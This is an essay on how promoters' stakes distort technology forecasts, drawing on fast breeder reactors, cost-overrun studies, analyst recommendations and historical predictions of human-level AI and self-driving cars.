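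India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam started its chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026). Construction began in 2004, and the government had planned to start the reactor in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, reported in *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) that the cost had risen from 34.9 billion rupees to 81.8 billion. In May the plant's owner was planning to feed power into the grid in stages from December 2026, according to DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation before PFBR deadline*.

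Anil Kakodkar, a former head of the department, said that India was now on its way to extracting "80-100 times more energy" from a given quantity of uranium, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Cisler's generation made the same argument, and the physics is sound. But the gain depends on reprocessing, and the plant for this reactor's fuel, originally due in 2014, is now due in December 2029.

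China has kept closer to its schedule. It began building the CFR-600, a 600-megawatt fast reactor in Fujian, in 2017 and planned to start it in 2023. Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor*, found that by the middle of that year it was running at low power on highly enriched uranium from Russia, but that it had not connected to the grid by October. Kriventsev (2025), in *FR World Status*, a survey for the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists it as operating, but China has published little about its output. A second unit was due in 2026, and Power Magazine describes it as reportedly still under construction.

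The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which designed the CFR-600, has projected at least 200 gigawatts of fast reactors by 2050 and 1,400 by 2100. Reaching the 2050 target from two units would require capacity to double about every three years. The CFR-600 is designed for a breeding ratio of about 1.1. With the inventory and fuel use assumed earlier, such a reactor would take 40 years to produce enough surplus plutonium to start another, so nearly all of the starting plutonium would have to come from ordinary reactors.

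Russia plans nine more fast reactors by 2042, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia plans to build nine fast neutron nuclear power units by 2042*. The next large one, the BN-1200, got its construction licence in April 2025, and builders are due to pour the first concrete in June 2027. Its designers originally wanted a breeding ratio of 1.2, rising to 1.45 with better fuel, but have settled for about 1, partly to make the reactor safer and cheaper.

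In the United States the leading project is Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building with GE Vernova Hitachi at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave it a construction permit, the first in over 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, and the builders expect to finish around 2030. Oklo broke ground on a smaller fast reactor in Idaho in 2025. Natrium will run on newly enriched uranium and will not recycle its fuel. If it succeeds, it will show that Cisler's engineers made a sound choice in using sodium coolant, but not whether anyone needs to breed fuel.

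### The advocates' case

People who still believe in breeders see them as a technical success that arrived before anyone needed them. They can point to more than 400 reactor-years of experience with fast reactors. In April 1986, operators at EBR-II disabled the normal shutdown systems and switched off the main cooling pumps at full power. The reactor's power fell almost to zero within about five minutes, and nothing was damaged. Phénix bred more fuel than its designers had promised, and the BN-600 has sold electricity for over 40 years.

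Advocates also blame politicians. The World Nuclear Association is partly right to attribute the closure of Superphénix to politics. The government that closed the plant relied on the Greens, and the reactor had been running well in 1996, its last year of operation. But it was also too expensive, as Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said. The Integral Fast Reactor, a programme built around EBR-II that aimed to reprocess fuel on site without ever separating pure plutonium, is a better example for the advocates. Congress ended it in 1994, three years before it was due for completion, so its supporters can fairly say that nobody knows whether it would have worked.

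Their strongest argument is that uranium could run short in the future. If governments met all of their existing targets, the world would have 1,457 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2050. At the 2007 rate of 180 tons of uranium per gigawatt a year, that fleet would need about 260,000 tons a year, or nearly 16 million tons over 60 years. That is more than the 13 million tons that governments listed in 2008 as known or likely to be found at under $130 a kilogram. A country planning for the whole life of its reactors could reasonably want a working breeder design in reserve. Rosatom, the Russian state company that builds breeders, goes further and calls fast reactors with recycled fuel "a prerequisite" for the long-term existence of nuclear power.

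The argument depends on forecasts that nuclear power will grow rapidly and that uranium supply will not respond to price, and both kinds of forecast have poor records. The growth targets include 559 gigawatts for which no one has identified a project, and meeting them would require countries to start about six times as many reactors a year as they do now. If uranium doubled from $130 to $260 a kilogram, electricity from a light-water reactor would cost only 0.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, and miners would have a strong reason to look for more uranium. Specialists still disagree about breeders. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of the 2010 report, did not share its overview's pessimism about them.

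### False, early or conditional

Advocates who call the breeder premature are making a different claim from those who say politicians killed it. A forecast is false if it gives a date or a fact and events contradict it. It is early if the event happens later than predicted. Until the event happens, calling a forecast early is itself a forecast, and supporters can defend almost any prediction that way. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if, for example, funding continues. If funding stops, the forecast goes untested, unless funding stopped because the project was already going badly. Governments that stop paying for a reactor after its cost has multiplied are responding to the forecast's failure.

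The Detroit team was wrong in its central claim of 1953, that nuclear power would pay only with breeders. Fermi also wrongly predicted that the first country to develop a breeder would have a great competitive advantage. Russia has led breeder development for decades, but the reactors it sells abroad are nearly all water-cooled.

The AEC forecast 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960, but the country did not pass that level until around 1967. McKinney's panel gave 135 gigawatts as a possible figure for 1980. The United States has never had much more than 100, so the figure was wrong for 1980 and has still not been reached 46 years later. Cisler expected Fermi 1 to start earlier than it did, and he was wrong about its cost and output.

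The AEC also said in 1953 that competitive nuclear power was achievable in the foreseeable future if the nation kept up a strong effort, and this was roughly right. The nation kept up that effort, and within about fifteen years utilities were ordering light-water reactors in large numbers, though partly because manufacturers quoted optimistic prices.

Cisler's belief that breeders would dominate is harder to classify because it had no date. Lack of funding is a poor explanation for why it has not come true. The American government spent about $16 billion, in 2011 dollars, on sodium-cooled fast reactors up to 1985, and the Soviet Union and Russia together have spent an estimated $12 billion. Nixon later promised a demonstration by 1980, and its funding lasted until 1983. Someone could still argue that Cisler was just early, but he was deciding in 1956 what his company should build, and for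 that decision a forecast at least 70 years early is as bad as a false one. His claim that the fuel supply would be nearly limitless was conditional on the world building breeders, and Phénix suggests that it would have been broadly true.

### What the promoters could have foreseen

The forecasters had good evidence that uranium might prove plentiful. Jeffries warned in 1944 that higher prices would bring large discoveries, and by January 1956 McKinney's panel thought the United States might soon have more uranium than civilian reactors could use. Fear of a shortage was still reasonable in 1953, when the government was buying all the ore it could get for weapons, but by 1956 it was a weaker reason to commit to a large breeder.

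They could also have expected a breeder to cost more, though they could not have known how much more, because sodium cooling and reprocessing required equipment that a water-cooled reactor did not need. The General Advisory Committee had told Strauss in 1954 that a breeder had little hope of producing competitive power early. Brooks and Rickover had both warned about reliability before Cisler's company poured any concrete.

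Hardly anyone in the 1950s foresaw the slowdown in electricity demand. Demand had grown fast for as long as most utility executives had worked in the industry, and the oil shock that helped end that growth came in 1973. Cisler deserves little blame for missing the slowdown. The error affected forecasts for every kind of reactor, so it cannot explain why light-water reactors beat breeders.

Nobody could have predicted India's test in particular, but in 1946 a State Department committee, with Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants, warned that plants making plutonium for power could also make it for bombs. It proposed putting such plants under international ownership. In 1953 the Detroit companies were counting on selling the government plutonium for bombs to help pay for their reactor.

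## How much a stake in the outcome distorts forecasts

Cisler and the AEC both stood to gain from the breeder, and both expected too much of it. This one case can't show that their stake caused the error, because people with nothing to gain also misjudge new technologies. To measure the effect of a stake, a researcher has to compare many forecasts from people who have one with forecasts of the same things from people who don't. Much of the research on promoters covers only the first group, so it measures how wrong they were but not how much of the error came from their stake.

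### First-of-a-kind plants

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why cost estimates for synthetic-fuel plants kept rising. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of which used some new technology. They compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the final costs. They removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in planned output, so most of the remaining difference was the estimators' own error.

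| Estimate, as a share of the actual cost | Range that companies usually expected | Average | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research and development | 60 to 140% | 49% | 27 to 72% |
| Second | 70 to 130% | 62% | 40 to 85% |
| Third | 80 to 120% | 78% | 63 to 92% |
| Fourth | 90 to 110% | 83% | 71 to 95% |
| Last, with detailed engineering complete | 95 to 105% | 93% | 85 to 101% |

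The earliest estimates covered only about half of what the plants cost. Outside causes such as inflation, regulators and bad luck, which companies usually blamed, accounted for only about a quarter of the total shortfall. Three things explained most of the variation in the rest: how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after starting up.

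Fermi 1 fits this pattern. Even after removing the full 40% rise in general prices up to 1970, the 1957 estimate by Cisler's company was 46 to 64% of the final cost, depending on whether the final figure includes the turbine. That is about as accurate as the first or second estimate for a RAND plant, but Cisler's company had already begun pouring concrete and should have known much more.

The companies RAND studied were spending their own money, so they had little to gain by fooling themselves. An engineer might still have skewed an estimate to get a project past his superiors, and Merrow and colleagues did not test for that. An earlier RAND review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), tied errors in several kinds of large project to much the same causes. Novelty and poor project definition can therefore produce errors as large as Fermi 1's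 without any dishonesty. They don't excuse the promoters, because a company can identify both early and allow for them.

### Share analysts and their banks' clients

The stock market offers the cleanest comparison. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank organises the sale. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and it often pays them partly for helping to win such business. Its analysts therefore have a stake in rating the company well, while analysts at other banks have a smaller stake or none.

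Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) covers 391 American companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of the sales, analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from the bank that led the sale and 102 from other firms. Twelve months after a recommendation, shares that the lead bank had recommended were 5.3 percentage points behind those of companies of similar size, while shares that other firms had recommended were 13.1 points ahead. The gap of about 18 points is large, though it comes from only two years of new listings.

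At 12 of the 14 main banks, recommendations for companies that were not clients did better than those for clients, so weak analysts at particular banks do not explain the gap.

A company's own bank has also examined its finances closely, so its analysts should know more than anyone else. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that this made favourable research from a conflicted bank useful, because it credibly conveyed good inside news that securities law made costly for the company to publish. That may have been true of some recommendations, but shares in the banks' clients did worse than the other recommended shares, so better information did not outweigh the conflict in general.

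Investors seem to have allowed for the conflict of interest, but not nearly enough. In the three days around a recommendation, share prices rose 2.7% relative to similar companies if it came from the company's own bank, and 4.4% if it came from another firm. That difference of 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, was about a tenth of the gap that opened over the following year.

### Railways, bridges and roads

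The best-known evidence on promoters comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 projects in 20 countries with the estimates decision-makers had when they chose to build. In real terms, 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

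Forecasts of demand were worse. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), passenger numbers differed from the forecast by more than 20% on 84% of rail projects, and traffic differed by that much on half of road projects. The errors also tended toward optimism. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a later paper from the same line of research, reports that forecasters overestimated the benefits of most projects.

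None of this evidence compares promoters with neutral forecasters. The closest comparison is between railways and roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a low estimate helps railway promoters more than American highway departments, because the promoters often have to win a vote or a competitive grant, while the departments get most of their money by formula. The errors are indeed larger for railways. But railways are also more complicated than roads, and complexity was enough to increase the error at the plants RAND studied.

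### Nuclear experts

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which 67 American and European specialists from industry, academia and public institutions estimated the cost of building various reactors in 2030. Industry experts gave the highest estimates, about 32% above those of academics, while experts from public institutions were about 14% above the academics. If a stake in nuclear power made people hopeful, the industry experts should have given the lowest estimates.

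Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials and licensing, which university researchers can overlook. Experience may also explain why Americans expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did, since Europeans had recently watched nuclear projects overrun.

The industry result is based on few people. *Expert Judgements about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, which covers two of the three surveys, counts only 14 people with substantial private-sector experience among 60 experts. The forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can yet check who was right. The academics also had a stake, because the surveys asked how far public research spending would reduce costs, and universities receive some of that money.

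Even so, the survey is evidence that people in an industry don't always exaggerate its prospects. These experts weren't asking anyone to approve a project. The utility executives who attacked "too cheap to meter" expected their customers to hold them to it. A stake in the outcome seems to produce optimism mainly when a hopeful forecast brings in money or support and the forecaster won't suffer if it is wrong.

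The pattern also varies by technology. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, pooled surveys of 215 experts on five energy technologies. They compared each expert's best-case cost, meaning the cost for which the expert saw only a 10% chance that the actual cost would be lower. Academics were more optimistic than industry experts about nuclear power and less optimistic about biofuels. The two groups did not clearly differ on solar power.

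### Optimism, deception and selection

A promoter's forecast can go wrong in three ways. The promoter may sincerely overestimate how fast, cheaply or well the project will go, which psychologists call optimism bias. Or the promoter may knowingly publish a favourable number to win approval or money, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. The error may also come from how forecasters are selected. People who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it, investors back the most hopeful of them, and journalists quote the boldest. The forecasts that reach the public can then be much too optimistic even if the average specialist is not.

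Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying best explains the overruns in transport, though they say they have not proved it. They argue that honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that sincere optimists would have learned from their mistakes over 70 years. They also rely on interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a project that a local politician wanted. These interviews are strong evidence that deception happens, but they cover too few projects to show how common it is.

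Others doubt that most promoters are lying. An Access Magazine commentary on the study argued that deliberate falsifiers are less common than people who "earnestly believe they are honest professionals" while promising low costs and high ridership. The lack of improvement over 70 years doesn't settle the question either. A city may build one metro in a generation, and its planners have often retired by the time the next one starts, so the profession can keep repeating a mistake even if each planner learns from it. By 2021 Flyvbjerg himself, writing with Dirk Bester, was putting more weight on psychology. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021), they trace overruns to planners who keep underestimating geology, complexity and changes of plan. They name overconfidence as a cause alongside strategic misrepresentation.

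Selection weakens the argument from one-sided errors. Suppose three cities each propose a railway, and all three would really cost the same. Each city makes an honest estimate, with errors that are as likely to be high as low and have a standard deviation of 25%. The government funds the railway that looks cheapest. The winning estimate is too high only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so it is too low 87.5% of the time. On average it is about 21% too low, so the railway costs roughly 30% more than planned. Economists call this the winner's curse. With these invented numbers, the results are close to the 86% and 28% in the real data, although nobody in the example is dishonest or even optimistic. Selection could also explain the smaller overruns on roads, since there is less of it when governments hand out money by formula.

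The share recommendations show signs of deliberate bias. Some of the optimism may arise because companies can choose banks whose analysts already like them. But shares recommended by the company's own bank had typically fallen over the previous month, relative to similar companies, while those recommended by other firms had risen. One would expect this if banks used recommendations to prop up their clients' shares. Michaely and Womack also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo, published in 1992, setting out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

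Sincere optimism and selection fit the breeder forecasts better than lying does. Cisler risked his company's money on his belief, and the AEC openly admitted that its discount rate was out of date. Selection also played a part, because of the four industrial teams that reported in 1953, people remember the one whose leader went on to build a breeder.

People using a forecast may not need to know which of the three causes applies, because all of them make a promoter's figures too favourable. Planners can look up how far similar past projects (the reference class) overran, and raise the new estimate by that much. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* lists increases of 4 to 51% for stations and terminal buildings, and of 10 to 200% for new computer systems. The range for computer systems is wide because those projects differ so much from one another, and a technology that nobody has built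 has no close reference class.

### One step away from the work

Some promoters depend on other people's knowledge. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew how many judgements lay behind each accuracy figure and had doubts, as did opponents of the missiles. The most certain people were committed to the missiles and used the figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest among the people between the engineers and the opponents.

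The breeder's history looks similar in places. Unbehaun, who reported on EBR-I for the AEC, was more cautious than Cisler, who ran a power company, or President Nixon, who was even further from the laboratory. Zinn fits less well, because he designed breeders and firmly believed in them.

Surveys offer weak support for the idea that a stake in the outcome distorts forecasts. Nemet and colleagues found that academics gave uncertainty ranges about 12% wider than private-sector experts did. But experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by mail. The way researchers ask for forecasts may affect forecasters' confidence more than their employers do.

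### Interested forecasters who were right

Promoters have sometimes been right when more neutral experts were wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon worked out how a chain reaction might release that power. He applied for a patent in 1934, then spent years looking for money to test the idea. The first reactor ran in 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

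Rutherford had no money at stake and knew far more nuclear physics than Szilard. His reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind, firing particles at atoms one by one, which uses more energy than it releases. He went wrong by treating the known method as the only one. Szilard was partly lucky, since he first hoped to use beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and nobody discovered fission until 1938. His forecasts were not always reliable, as his estimate of the breeder's doubling time showed.

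Gordon Moore had a more ordinary commercial interest. In the 1960s he worked for Fairchild Semiconductor, which made computer chips, and plotted how several properties of chips changed over time. The number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth curve, later known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of Apple's chips had 57 billion in 2021, so the number doubled about every two years for half a century.

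Moore's forecast helped make itself true. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) explains that it worked so well that the industry's trade association adopted it in a formal plan. Companies then had a target and a reason to expect their competitors to meet it. The AEC also tried to make its breeder forecasts come true by organising an industry around them. But chipmakers could sell each new generation of chips and use the income to develop the next, whereas breeder developers needed decades of public money before they had anything to sell.

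Academic and official forecasters were too pessimistic about solar power for years. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, a 2022 paper by Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford, reviewed 2,905 projections from the energy models used in climate research. The average projection had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by more than 6% a year. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a drop of 23%, the most optimistic a drop of 46%, and the actual rate a drop of about 80%. Most of the modellers worked for universities and public institutions and had no stake in solar power, but their projections were still inaccurate.

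### Scoring many forecasts at once

Because it is easy to pick individual successes and failures to suit an argument, a few researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts instead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts that five authors made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. The paper also summarises earlier work, including studies by Fye, Mullins and colleagues (2013), Albright (2002), and Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011).

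| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events up to 10 years ahead | The event happened near the predicted year | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Albright | Technology in 2000, predicted in 1967 | Reviewers judged the forecast correct | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
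| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care, 30 years ahead | The development happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | A tested system existed somewhere in the world | 76% |

The results differ so much largely because the studies used different tests. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Fermi 1's planned start date would have failed that test, because the reactor was several years late and the allowance would have been little more than a year. Kott and Perconti asked only whether someone had built and tested the system, put it on sale or begun to use it. A 1953 forecast that a large breeder would be generating electricity by 1980 would have passed their test because of Russia's BN-600, even though breeders did not become cheap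 or common, which the test doesn't measure.

The high score has other weaknesses. Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, so a forecaster could do well by sticking to safe predictions. They also turned hedged forecasts into flat predictions, though this could only make the forecasters look worse. Kott and Perconti may have had a stake in the result themselves, since both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which manages long-term research, and they concluded that such forecasts are useful for managing it.

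These studies don't show how a stake in the outcome affects forecast accuracy. Kott and Perconti decided against comparing their five authors, and they did not record who stood to gain. The earlier results they report are broken down by field and by how far ahead people were forecasting, not by the forecaster's stake.

Military forecasts about sensing, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright found a similar difference and suggested that computing already had a steady record of falling costs and rising performance in 1967 that forecasters could extend. The breeder had no such record and is one of the physical technologies that people forecast less well, so its failure is a poorer guide to forecasts about computing.

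### Choosing a case because it failed

The breeder is a good warning about promoters because its outcome is well known, but that is also a reason to use it carefully. Promoters will always look wrong if we collect only famous failures, and sceptics will if we collect only successes such as Szilard, Moore and solar power.

The choice of example matters even within nuclear power. General Electric had at least as much to gain from its boiling-water reactor as Cisler had from the breeder, and the boiling-water reactor became one of the two main commercial designs. The AEC's 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low, so an author who picked it instead of the agency's figures from the 1970s could have concluded that interested agencies are too cautious.

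A fair test would start from a list of forecasts drawn up before anyone knew the results, and would count successes and failures separately for people with and without a stake. If 70 of 100 promoter forecasts failed, knowing about the stake would hardly matter if 65 of 100 independent forecasts failed too, but it would matter a great deal if only 30 did. The breeder case supplies one failure by promoters and no independent forecasts to compare it with. Michaely and Womack could make both counts for share recommendations because hundreds of those can be checked within a year. Forecasts of new technologies are rarer and take decades to resolve, and none of the studies described here includes both counts for them.

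## Forecasts of human-level AI before 2023

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI, meaning machines that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers have collected many of these forecasts in databases and have also surveyed specialists who weren't promoting a project, which allows a rough comparison of promoters with other forecasters.

### The founders of the field

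On 14 November 1957, at a dinner for operations researchers, Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. The two had recently helped to build a program that found proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk's four predictions. Simon and Newell expected that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

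None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and AI systems have since proved much more important theorems. Some critics admired computer-written music by the 1990s. Most psychologists still state their theories in words.

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the printed version of the talk, Simon and Newell presented their own research as the next advance in operations research, so they had a professional interest in being believed. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that the predictions were, in Simon and Newell's summary (*Letter to the Editor—Reply*, 1958), "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon never accepted this criticism. When Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged emails about the chess prediction, Simon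 called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The predictions were for "within ten years", and Simon's verdict is fair only if one ignores that deadline.

Two other AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, forecast the chess result much better. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, their 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict 1997. They were looking only two years ahead and had 30 years of data, while in 1957 the best programs could handle little more than the rudiments of the game.

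Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser, who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can keep a comparative advantage even in work that machines can do, so this hardly softens the claim. The forecast was wrong whether the twenty years are counted from 1960 or 1965.

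### The perceptron

In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy had revealed an early version of a computer that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The device was the perceptron, a simple neural network (a system of connected units that learns from examples by strengthening some of its connections). Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had received Navy money for the project since July 1957 and needed more to build the machine.

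Rosenblatt (1958) also made a bold claim in his own article, announcing a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". His evidence was much more modest. He calculated that a small perceptron shown 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new one correctly 85% of the time, and he reported that simulations on an IBM computer had confirmed his theory's main predictions. He listed possible uses such as translating speech, summarising articles and landing aircraft, but warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". That same July, the *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), published by his sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, described the simulations and a pilot machine about a year from completion, but did not mention consciousness or reproduction.

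Rosenblatt's finished machine learned to recognise letters. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a different approach to AI, proved that such simple networks had severe limits, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared. Interest in larger networks revived in the 1980s, and they came to dominate AI after 2012. They now translate speech and summarise articles, as Rosenblatt had hoped. He gave no date for these uses, so his forecast was correct but would have been little help to an investor in 1958.

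### Minsky and the 1970 interview

Minsky co-founded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, which depended on Pentagon money. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The problem was not substantially solved in that time, by any usual definition of a generation.

In Life magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky making a more extreme forecast, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". No such machine existed by 1978, but Minsky may never have said this. He denied it as soon as the article appeared, and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described abilities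 the robot did not have. The 1967 forecast is better evidence of Minsky's views because he wrote it himself.

The most famous forecasters of the period were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

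Forecasters did not need a personal stake to predict an early date. The statistician I. J. Good, who had no AI laboratory to support, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. But the need for funding did encourage exaggeration. In 1982 Patrick Winston, then head of the MIT AI laboratory, told Fortune that when funding was hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

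The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the field in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often called a task impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible with those methods, and computers have since done many of those tasks.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year plan to build "fifth-generation" computers that would understand speech, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. The ministry wanted Japan to lead the computer industry instead of following IBM, and the researchers wanted a decade of secure funding.

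Some Americans also gained from taking the plan seriously. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had co-founded two AI companies, co-wrote a 1983 book urging the United States to respond. American companies formed a research consortium, and the British government restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. As with reactors, one country's ambitious forecasts became a reason for others to spend.

Japan spent about $400 million on the project. By 1992 its engineers had built fast computers for running programs based on logic, but these could not hold a conversation or translate reliably. Ordinary commercial machines had also become fast enough to compete with them. Computers became good at speech and translation in the 2010s, mainly through neural networks, which the project had not relied on.

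Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, rather than human-level AI. Some of these made money, including one that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. So the decade's failures are weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI than the failures of the 1960s.

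### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, gave dates for a narrower achievement: a car that could drive itself anywhere without supervision.

| When | Musk's forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, "for sure" |
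| July 2020 | The basic functions for complete autonomy would be ready that year |
| January 2021 | Teslas would drive more reliably than people that year |
| January 2022 | He would be "shocked" if Teslas did not drive more safely than people that year |

Tesla met none of these deadlines. At the end of 2022 its system still needed a driver ready to take over. The company opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

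Musk's stake was unusually direct. From 2016 Tesla sold customers a "Full Self-Driving" package whose main feature did not yet exist, at a price that reached $15,000 in 2022. That year he said solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically zero. Missing the dates seems to have done him little harm, since Tesla's shares rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022. Other factors, such as rising car sales, also raised the share price, but investors did not punish the missed dates enough to stop him from setting new ones.

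Waymo, a Tesla competitor owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its cars used more sensors than Tesla's and stayed within an area Waymo had mapped in detail. Musk was therefore too optimistic more about cheap cars that could drive everywhere than about whether a computer could drive at all.

### Databases of forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers had collected them for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, by searching the literature back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

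Of the 95 forecasts, 34 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a forecaster who picks such a date seems to be working on something important but won't have to face the result before retiring. They found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

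They also mistakenly concluded that experts' dates looked the same as other people's. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, both of them agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. In a new analysis, Armstrong found that the clustering largely remained, although it varied by group. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

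AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, then cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person, added a few missing forecasts, and ended up with 65 forecasts. For each one, it recorded the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians below are for forecasts made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

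| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

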